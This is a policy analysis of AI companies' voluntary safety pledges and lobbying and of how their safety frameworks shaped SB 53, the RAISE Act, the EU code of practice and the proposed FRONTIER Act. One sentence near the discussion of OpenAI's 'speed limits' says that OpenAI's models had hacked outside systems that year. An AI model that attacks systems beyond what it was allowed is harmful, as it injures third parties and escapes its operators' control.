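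In early December the task force met the companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, takes its place in the list of companies.)

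It is too early to judge compliance. Outsiders should be able to check fairly easily whether each company has hired an auditor by the new year, but they will learn less from that than from an audit, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six quite different standards.

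Still, the accord had no dates in September and had five dated commitments ten weeks later. The companies accepted them although no law required them to, after a meeting with officials who can invite them back. That supervision is weak, but it is more than the signatories of the 2023 pledge faced.

### The bill that failed on the same day

On 29 September, while the White House was preparing or holding its ceremony, an objection in the Senate stopped a bill that would reportedly have made AI safety reviews mandatory. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked the Senate to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

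A bill to regulate the companies failed within hours of their promise to police themselves. The timing suggests that the accord forestalled the bill, but it is the only evidence of a connection. Cruz's reasons for objecting are unclear, and nobody seems to have cited the accord when he did.

Legislative calendars can easily make political dates coincide. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, California's later AI safety law, on 29 September 2025, because the state's calendar pushes such decisions to the end of September. In 2026, Warner expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the elections of 3 November, which made that week a natural time both to force a decision and to block one.

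Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, so the bill had poor prospects with or without a White House ceremony. Senators often use this procedure for bills that nobody opposes, but they also use it to make an opponent block something in public. Cruz's objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

Cruz's record explains his objection at least as well as the accord does. In 2025 he championed a moratorium on state AI laws. On 30 September, the day after he stopped Warner, he blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The accord's four layers have no bearing on deepfake lawsuits, so it can hardly have been his reason for blocking that bill. The simplest explanation for both objections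 is that Cruz opposes most new AI rules.

### Whether there was a law to hold off

Warner's request was one of several possible routes to a law. In September 2026, fear of AI had produced a rare bipartisan moment in Congress, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, and a separate bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a safety bill. On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the safety bill as the most likely vehicle for action that year.

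Those talks were already in trouble because the senators disagreed about how far to go. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still against regulation. Early on 29 September, before the signing, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the senators might fail to introduce a bill before the election.

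The stall came before the signing, so the signing couldn't have caused it. Senators might have eased off because they knew the White House was working on an accord, and private conversations about that would leave little evidence. But the disagreements over substance were public more than two weeks earlier and are enough to explain the stall.

The chance of a law also limits how much the accord could have prevented. Suppose that on the morning of 29 September Congress had a 5% chance of passing a binding safety law before the election. The probability that the accord stopped one would then be at most 5%. The effect could be larger over a longer period. If the accord reduced the chance of such a law by the end of 2028 from 40% to 30%, the effect would be twice as large, but no one could have observed it yet.

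The evidence was better in the 1999 case of online privacy, because the Federal Trade Commission itself cited the industry's efforts as a reason to wait. The equivalent for the accord would be a senator who had supported a safety bill, then dropped it and cited the audits. White House statements come closer to this than anything known from the Senate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration held that preference before the accord existed.

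### Sacks's reading and Amodei's

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the accord as an achievement that needed no follow-up, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a start. The text can support either view. Sacks can argue that a law seems unnecessary because the companies have accepted the duties whether or not one exists. Amodei can point to the sentence about codification, though its wording, "may make sense," gives little reason to expect a statute.

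Events since the signing don't settle the argument. The December deadlines suggest that the accord was a beginning, and Amodei treated it as one when he published an outline of a federal law in November. But the deadlines are as voluntary as the accord, so the government has made the pledge more detailed without moving closer to a law, and Sacks could be content with that. The next serious bill will be better evidence. If Amodei is right, it should contain something like the four layers, and the signatories should support it. If Sacks's view prevails, officials will oppose the bill on the grounds that the companies already have auditors.

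Amodei's signature is weak evidence of which outcome Anthropic expected. Basu describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman", and refusing to sign beside the president could have worsened relations. A company would have had reason to attend whether it wanted a law or wanted to avoid one.

### Why governments ask for pledges

A government that cannot or will not legislate can ask companies for safety pledges so that it has something to show, though companies are more often suspected of offering pledges to avoid legislation. The Biden White House could bring seven companies together in 2023 much faster than it could get a bill through a divided Congress. The hosts of the Seoul summit had no power to make law for companies based in other countries. One of them, Britain, also had little wish to legislate at home, since Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said in October 2023 that it would not "rush to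 regulate".

In 2026 the obstacle to legislation was mostly unwillingness. Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would keep to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This complicates the timing test, because a president who opposes regulation makes a law less likely and a pledge more likely. Pledges would then tend to coincide with the absence of laws even if they had no effect on legislation.

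A pledge can still make inaction easier to defend. An official who refuses to regulate after a run of hacking incidents has a stronger case if they can point to outside auditors and a board committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent would leave "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability to show for it". On that view, the damage comes from how long a pledge takes the place of a law, which the companies only partly control.

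The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The history of nuclear power supports this. Plant managers took their industry's inspectors more seriously because a regulator could shut down their plants. The accord's signatories have less to fear from a law, because the president who would have to sign it has said that AI companies should police themselves. They may have more to fear from the president himself, since a company that missed the December deadline would have to explain itself to a task force that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, even though it would have broken no rule. Companies that want federal contracts or lenient treatment elsewhere might hire an auditor on time for that reason.

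## How companies use their safety commitments in lobbying

AI companies make their safety pledges in public but do most of their lobbying in private. To find out whether lobbyists cite a company's safety commitments, or ask for laws that match them, outsiders have to piece together evidence from official filings, a few letters and papers that became public, and the accounts of people who dealt with the lobbyists.

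### What the filings leave out

Companies' quarterly federal lobbying reports in the United States often include bill numbers as well as spending and issues. But a company doesn't have to name the officials its lobbyists met or say whether it wanted a bill to pass, so two companies on opposite sides of a bill could file almost identical reports. States have their own disclosure rules, so the federal reports are of little use for following the fights over AI bills in California.

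Companies that lobby EU institutions join a public register, where they give their yearly lobbying costs as a range and name the laws they are trying to influence. Commissioners and senior officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists. These records are better evidence of who got access than of what anyone asked for. An expert interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* cited a count for 2023 in which 77% of high-level European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the industry. Anyone can also ask the Commission for documents it holds, including papers it received from companies, whereas the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress.

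### The sums

Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than companies whose main business is AI. Most of the annual figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The quarterly figures come from its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

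| Company | 2025, $ million | Change from 2024 | April to June 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | Up about 8% | Nearly 6 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | 16.62 | Up nearly 12% | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | Down 2% | About 3 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | Up about 70% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | Less than 3.6 | Not available | 1.97 |

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is an upper limit, inferred from its 2026 spending. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The half-year total was about $3.6 million, including the $1.6 million for the first quarter reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

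*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's lobbying spending at $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) gives a combined $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the same quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, perhaps because one adds outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. Comparing Issue One's second-quarter total with POGO's third-quarter total would greatly overstate the growth.

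These lobbying figures cannot show that safety commitments gave any company influence. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety and chip exports as well as AI regulation in late 2025, and companies don't have to break down their lobbying totals by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* finds that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but such work can mean anything from data centres to government contracts.

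OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed safety frameworks and small lobbying budgets. Their budgets may be small because they are younger companies with fewer disputes in Washington than Meta, which was also fighting a long-running monopoly case. This explanation is simpler than the idea that credibility saves them money.

Companies spend more on lobbying when more is at stake, whichever outcome they want. Anthropic's record lobbying spending in the second quarter included work on AI safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO reported in the same article that some of the companies favour more oversight.

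### OpenAI's paper on the EU's AI Act

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. TIME obtained the paper from the European Commission and published Billy Perrigo's article about it in June 2023. The paper is one of the few documents that show a company citing its own safety work in private lobbying.

The draft placed heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Some lawmakers wanted general-purpose models to count as high-risk too. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose output people might mistake for human work, and it wanted some uses in education and employment left out of the high-risk category. In the paper, OpenAI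 described its precautions against misuse, called its approach "industry-leading", and objected that the draft might still classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI later said that officials had asked for an overview of how it deployed its models safely.

Eight months after OpenAI sent the paper, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that OpenAI boasted of its safety work but refused when anyone suggested making it the legal minimum.

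The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman was talking about models more powerful than GPT-3, and someone can want licences for those without wanting heavy duties on every general-purpose model. The high-risk duties also went well beyond OpenAI's existing precautions. OpenAI also asked to be allowed to update models quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment, which seems reasonable. But it did offer its voluntary precautions as a reason to keep its products out of the strictest category, and did not propose making them mandatory for everyone instead, which is close to what critics of safety commitments describe.

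The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, because Google and Microsoft had also argued that the burden should fall mainly on companies that put general-purpose AI to high-risk uses. The law adopted in 2024 also set specific requirements for general-purpose models, including tests and risk reduction for the most powerful ones.

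The EU came closest to replacing those duties with promises in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The other negotiators didn't accept the proposal. France had a young AI company, Mistral, to protect. Two experts independently told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. National interest explains the proposal better than trust in anyone's safety commitments does.

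### SB 1047, provision by provision

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Over the next three months, all four wrote to California officials about SB 1047, a state bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The table compares its main provisions, before the August amendments, with what the companies had promised by then.

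| Provision of SB 1047 | Had the companies already promised it? |
|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety plan | Yes, at Seoul |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Mostly, at Seoul, but with thresholds that each company sets |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Partly; the 2023 White House pledge included testing by outsiders |
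| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Partly; the 2023 pledge included sharing information about risks |
| Face lawsuits by the state's attorney general | No |

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, cited the companies' own commitments against OpenAI. He replied that the bill only required large AI companies to do what they had already committed to do, and that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision.

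OpenAI could prefer federal law without contradicting its voluntary promises. But no comparable federal law was close to passing in August 2024, so its position amounted to having no such law for the time being. The legal duties covered in the first two rows of the table closely resembled OpenAI's own promises, and OpenAI resisted them without giving a reason why they were wrong in themselves.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta's main objection was that developers who release their models openly could be liable for what other people did with modified copies. None of the companies had promised to accept such liability, so Meta wasn't contradicting itself, but it could have raised this objection without opposing the whole bill.

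Elon Musk publicly supported the bill, although xAI had not yet published a safety framework. This suggests that having a framework is not a reliable sign that a company will accept regulation, though Musk may have had other motives, including his feud with OpenAI.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and let the attorney general punish a company only after its model had caused a catastrophe, rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand. The quality of a company's safety plan would help determine how much blame it deserved. Wiener accepted several of these changes in mid-August. They weakened the bill by removing most of the state's power to act before anything went wrong.

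Anthropic's scaling policy is entirely about acting before anything goes wrong. In its lobbying, however, the company asked that nobody outside it be able to penalise it for choosing poor precautions until people had been hurt. It was not asking for permission to skip precautions, and it argued, reasonably, that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules about them. But Anthropic already judged its own precautions under its voluntary policy, and its proposal would largely have preserved that arrangement.

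On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. In November, after the veto, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic had felt quite positive about the bill by the end. He compared the bill's main ideas to those of the company's own policy, and argued that a law was necessary because some companies had no such policy. The letter is better evidence of how Anthropic lobbied, because Newsom received it while he was still deciding and could have found reasons in it to veto the bill.

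It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's reputation for safety won it the amendments. A state senator who cares about safety would naturally pay attention to a company that seems to care too. But Wiener also needed votes in the State Assembly, and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill, so he had other reasons to soften it.

### Offering tests in exchange for legal relief

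In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed treating voluntary commitments as a substitute for complying with state law. Under the proposal, companies would voluntarily let a federal body test their models for national security risks, and in return the federal government would protect them from state laws on frontier model safety.

OpenAI aimed the second version at California. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom while the legislature was considering SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. He suggested that California treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

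OpenAI had already signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 and had just signed the EU code, so under the August proposal it would have gained relief from California's rules without promising anything new.

The two alternatives also differ greatly in strength. The EU code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with a binding law, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks that law. A testing agreement with a federal agency carries no penalty, and a company can usually leave it. California would have accepted either as equal to its own statute, and a company would have received relief when it signed, regardless of how it behaved afterwards.

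There is a good argument for part of OpenAI's proposal. Making a company run the same test for three governments wastes staff time that could go to safety work. A state with few experts might also learn more from a federal laboratory's results than from its own inspections. California could have kept these benefits by accepting another government's test results as evidence while still requiring the company to meet the state's standard, which OpenAI proposed to replace.

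These proposals are the clearest evidence that a company has tried to use safety commitments to obtain lighter regulation, because OpenAI stated the exchange openly. There is much less evidence that the attempt worked. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, creating a task force to challenge them in court. Issue One counts the order among the technology industry's biggest wins of the year. But the order didn't require companies to submit to testing in return, so their safety commitments were probably not the reason they got it.

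### What policy experts say about influence

Documents like these became public partly by luck, so they may not be typical. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to get a broader picture. They were studying regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a law that companies helped to write isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

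They held 17 interviews, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
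| The status of technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Experts worried that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the 2023 White House pledge "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. One, a leader at a US think tank, described companies sharing selected examples of responsible practice, partly to suggest that there was less need for government to intervene and partly to shape officials' ideas of good practice. These aims conflict, since the first would result in no law and the second in a law that resembles the company's own policy.

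A former congressional staffer said a large company might want the law to require what it already does, because it would avoid new compliance costs and its competitors would have to catch up. Most of the experts worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where training a model could cost a billion dollars.

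Wei and colleagues conclude that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, though they rely on press reports for this, including the one in TIME. A congressional staffer reported that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore welcome regulation in its own name while an association it pays for opposes the bill, and the company's own filings would not show the difference.

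The interviews are good evidence that these channels exist and of how they work, but the counts are weaker evidence of how much each one matters. Wei showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which were most relevant, so the 15 mentions of agenda-setting partly reflect its contents. The sample wasn't random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Only two interviewees were current or former congressional staff. The others could describe what companies tried to do but were mostly guessing about whether legislators believed them.

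Most of the experts didn't think US AI policy had been captured as of early 2024. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial and that setting an agenda isn't always harmful.

### Whether a good reputation opens doors

A good reputation might help a company gain access to officials even if they don't believe its promises. Timothy Werner tested a similar idea in *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (2015), using testimony before Congress as a measure of access, and found that companies with better reputations for social responsibility had more access. His result makes it plausible that a safety commitment could help an AI company get a hearing, since politicians have reason to avoid appearing with a company that voters dislike.

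Access is only a first step towards influence, and committees sometimes invite a company to criticise it. The companies in Werner's study also built their reputations in many ways over many years, and one published policy may add little. Meta gained access in 2026 despite losing in court. According to Issue One, the White House named Mark Zuckerberg to its AI advisory council hours after juries in two states had found Meta negligent in cases about harm to children. Meta has the largest lobbying budget in the industry and may need a good reputation less than a smaller company does.

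### Election money in 2026

Campaign donors need credibility even less, so their spending is useful mainly for comparing what companies publish with what they fund. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the November 2026 congressional elections.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm with large AI investments, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors, and gave their own money rather than OpenAI's.

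Public First wants stronger safeguards, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to an associated group, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls that group a super PAC, but Sledge describes it as a non-profit and notes that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work, which frees more of its remaining funds for campaigns.

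Many published totals mix these kinds of money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to the industry's super PACs and non-profits at more than $180 million, but that total includes donations from companies and individuals on both sides of the argument about regulation.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge puts the total for both networks at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of regulation in his place.

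The networks were much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge reports that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and links this to public anger over data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. It mostly backed candidates in safe seats, where a win is poor evidence that the money had any effect. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Stan reports that in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

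Anthropic donated to a cause that resembles its published commitments, which is consistent with both sincerity and commercial interest. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, who believes that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's public calls for regulation. They fit its 2025 lobbying much better, since OpenAI had asked for federal protection from state laws. Brockman is entitled to his own politics, but a legislator who has watched a super PAC spend $8 million against a safety law's author may not distinguish between the company and its president.

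Google and Meta spent company money on California elections. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, report that the technology industry put tens of millions of dollars into races whose winners could shape the state's AI rules and the future of its data centres. Both companies have published safety frameworks, and both signed the White House accord a few weeks before the vote.

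Two days before the election, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would press Congress for mandatory safeguards, which Lehane called "speed limits", on the most powerful AI systems. Lehane attributed the urgency to the models' rapidly advancing capabilities. That may well be true, given that OpenAI's own models had hacked outside systems that year. But OpenAI also expected a harsher Congress, and a company that thinks a law is coming has good reason to propose one first. No company had promised to accept the outside enforcer in SB 1047, so OpenAI's response to a bill that includes one would be better evidence of what it wants than its own proposals.

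## How company safety frameworks become the text of laws

Codification, which turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty, is the most direct way for a safety commitment to shape regulation. Lobbyists usually have to change a bill that someone else wrote, but much of that work is unnecessary if the bill starts from a company's own policy. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all adopted rules built around the safety framework, a document that several AI companies were already publishing.

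### Why legislators borrow from companies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and the Seoul commitments then spread the practice to companies that had shown less interest. Amodei tries to speed up this copying by asking recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

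A legislator who wants to regulate AI has good reasons to start from what companies already do. This saves work for an office without engineers, and existing practice is some proof that a requirement is feasible. A company that already follows a practice will also find it awkward to tell a committee that it can't be done. But legislators who start this way begin with the measures companies chose for themselves, and may never consider the ones the companies rejected.

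California's SB 53 shows how hard it can be to say who wrote a law. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that the state require more transparency from AI companies. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei used an op-ed that month to call for a federal requirement that developers post their testing methods, risk-mitigation steps and release criteria online. Anthropic published a fuller proposal on 7 July. Two days later, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to add similar duties.

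Two days is too short for Anthropic's proposal to have been the main source, and Wiener credited the academics. But the academics had studied the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's largest contribution to SB 53 was probably publishing a framework in 2023, before there was a bill to influence.

### The duty to publish a framework

The table shows this duty first in the companies' policies, then in three sets of rules and one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the version of New York's RAISE Act amended after passage.

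| Text | Who sets the risk thresholds | Who can read the framework | Outside check | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks before 2025 | The company | The public | Optional | Usually none |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | The company | The public | None required | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | The company | The public | None required | 72 hours |
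| EU code of practice (2025) | The company, but it must cover four risks that the code names | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed, 2026) | The company, within federal minimum requirements | The public, with redactions | Yearly audit; licensed evaluators for the largest companies | 72 hours |

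SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The companies already wrote and published their frameworks, so the important addition is the duty to comply, which makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework. A company must also publish its reasons for any major change to the framework within 30 days, and report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally.

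The most demanding voluntary promise, made at Seoul, was not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky. SB 53 does not include that promise. It only requires a company to describe how it makes such decisions. A company could write that it would weigh the risks against the benefits and might release the model anyway, and it would comply with the law by following that policy.

A company can also comply by writing very little. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who works on policy at the legal research group LawAI, gives xAI as an example, describing its framework as "barebones". Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more detail under SB 53, but still thinks this light approach was right for a state law.

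New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the bill with California's approach. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee the law.

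The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI differs more from the companies' policies. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from hundreds of organisations, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, but need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps deal with the risks. Officials therefore learn more than they would in California, but journalists and researchers may learn less.

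The EU code names four risks that companies must consider, including harmful manipulation, which some of them had left out of their frameworks. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In April 2025, three months before the EU published the code, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, though the code may not have been the reason.

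The duty to report incidents has a different origin. Early company frameworks included little about telling a government when something went wrong, but legislators had models for such a duty in aviation and cybersecurity. Legislators copied company practice where it existed, and each legislature made its own choice where it didn't, which is probably why the wording on frameworks hardly varies while the deadlines in the table vary so much.

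### Whether the law sets a floor or a ceiling

Supporters of codification expect it to hold companies to good practice. A voluntary framework is easiest to abandon when competition is fierce, and it does not bind companies that never wrote one. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

SB 53 only partly turns company safety frameworks into law. It requires companies to keep a framework but lets them rewrite it if they publish their reasons.

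Critics worry that writing company frameworks into law makes stricter laws less likely. Once legislators have passed an AI safety law, they may feel that they have dealt with the subject, and companies can point to that law when anyone proposes a stricter one. New York is good evidence for this, because California's text replaced a stricter bill that had already passed both houses there. This is a much clearer case of displacement than the White House accord, but New York gave up its bill for another state's law, and companies' voluntary commitments were involved only indirectly.

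Illinois built on the same borrowed text that had held New York back. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, with transparency duties that Bullock calls substantially identical to California's, and added a requirement for independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the bill as a response to the California and New York laws and notes that the federal proposal then expanded its audit requirement.

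Whether a law is a floor or a ceiling depends mainly on whether anyone may add to it. States can build on each other's laws as long as Congress lets them. A federal law that preempts state laws would end that, so it matters a great deal how strong the federal text is and how easily officials can update it.

When a law borrows text from company frameworks, regulators may also have to keep looking to the industry for guidance. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how it takes account of standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and the FRONTIER Act has similar wording. Weak tests would therefore count as accepted practice if all the large companies used them.

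### Who supported SB 53 and the EU code

If these rules were expensive for careless companies, we would expect those companies to oppose them most strongly. The companies' public positions match this expectation only loosely.

| Company | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it in September 2025 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Asked California to accept other commitments instead; welcomed the law once it passed | Signed |
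| Google | No prominent position | Signed, with public reservations |
| Meta | Called the law a positive step once it passed | Refused |
| Microsoft | No prominent position | Signed |
| xAI | No prominent position | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

Industry associations openly opposed SB 53 more than individual companies did. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, whose members include several of the largest technology companies, both argued against it. Their opposition let individual companies stay quiet.

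xAI's choice is the most informative one in the table. It accepted the chapter that most resembles a frontier safety framework and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. It signed weeks before it published the final version of its own framework. A company without much of a safety record evidently didn't expect the safety chapter to cost it much, which is some evidence for the low ceiling. On the other hand, xAI now has duties under that chapter that it didn't have before, as the supporters of codification hoped.

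Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show compliance in another way. Its objection covered the whole code, so its view of the safety chapter is unclear.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is only limited evidence that it favors strict regulation, because days before the company announced its support, legislators had removed a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. But Anthropic later supported the Illinois bill, which does require audits. In a social media post in early December 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had also pressed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. This is Amodei's own account, but a company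 that wanted no rules stricter than California's would have little reason to push for such bills.

A company might also support a safety law for another commercial reason. It can profit from a rule that raises everyone's costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs in 1983. David Sacks accused Anthropic of something similar in October 2025, saying it was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear and was harming startups. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that Amodei replied with a long statement about what he called "inaccurate claims". One of his points was that SB 53's main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

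That exemption makes the accusation fairly weak for SB 53. If following the law cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and most companies of that size would have a safety team anyway.

The FRONTIER Act would cover smaller companies. Its middle tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. At that threshold, the same $10 million a year would take 60% of a company's revenue, though only 3% of its AI spending. A startup with that much investment could afford it, but the cost would be a much heavier burden than for Anthropic or Google. Some critics of Amodei's December post suspected he was really targeting companies that release their models openly, 华尔街见闻 reports. Those companies can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a law that let officials withdraw dangerous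 models might push regulators to block open releases in advance.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier AI began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written, mainly because it would have suspended every state law that specifically regulated AI development. He also found that some of the draft's transparency provisions came "almost verbatim" from SB 53.

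Within a week, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

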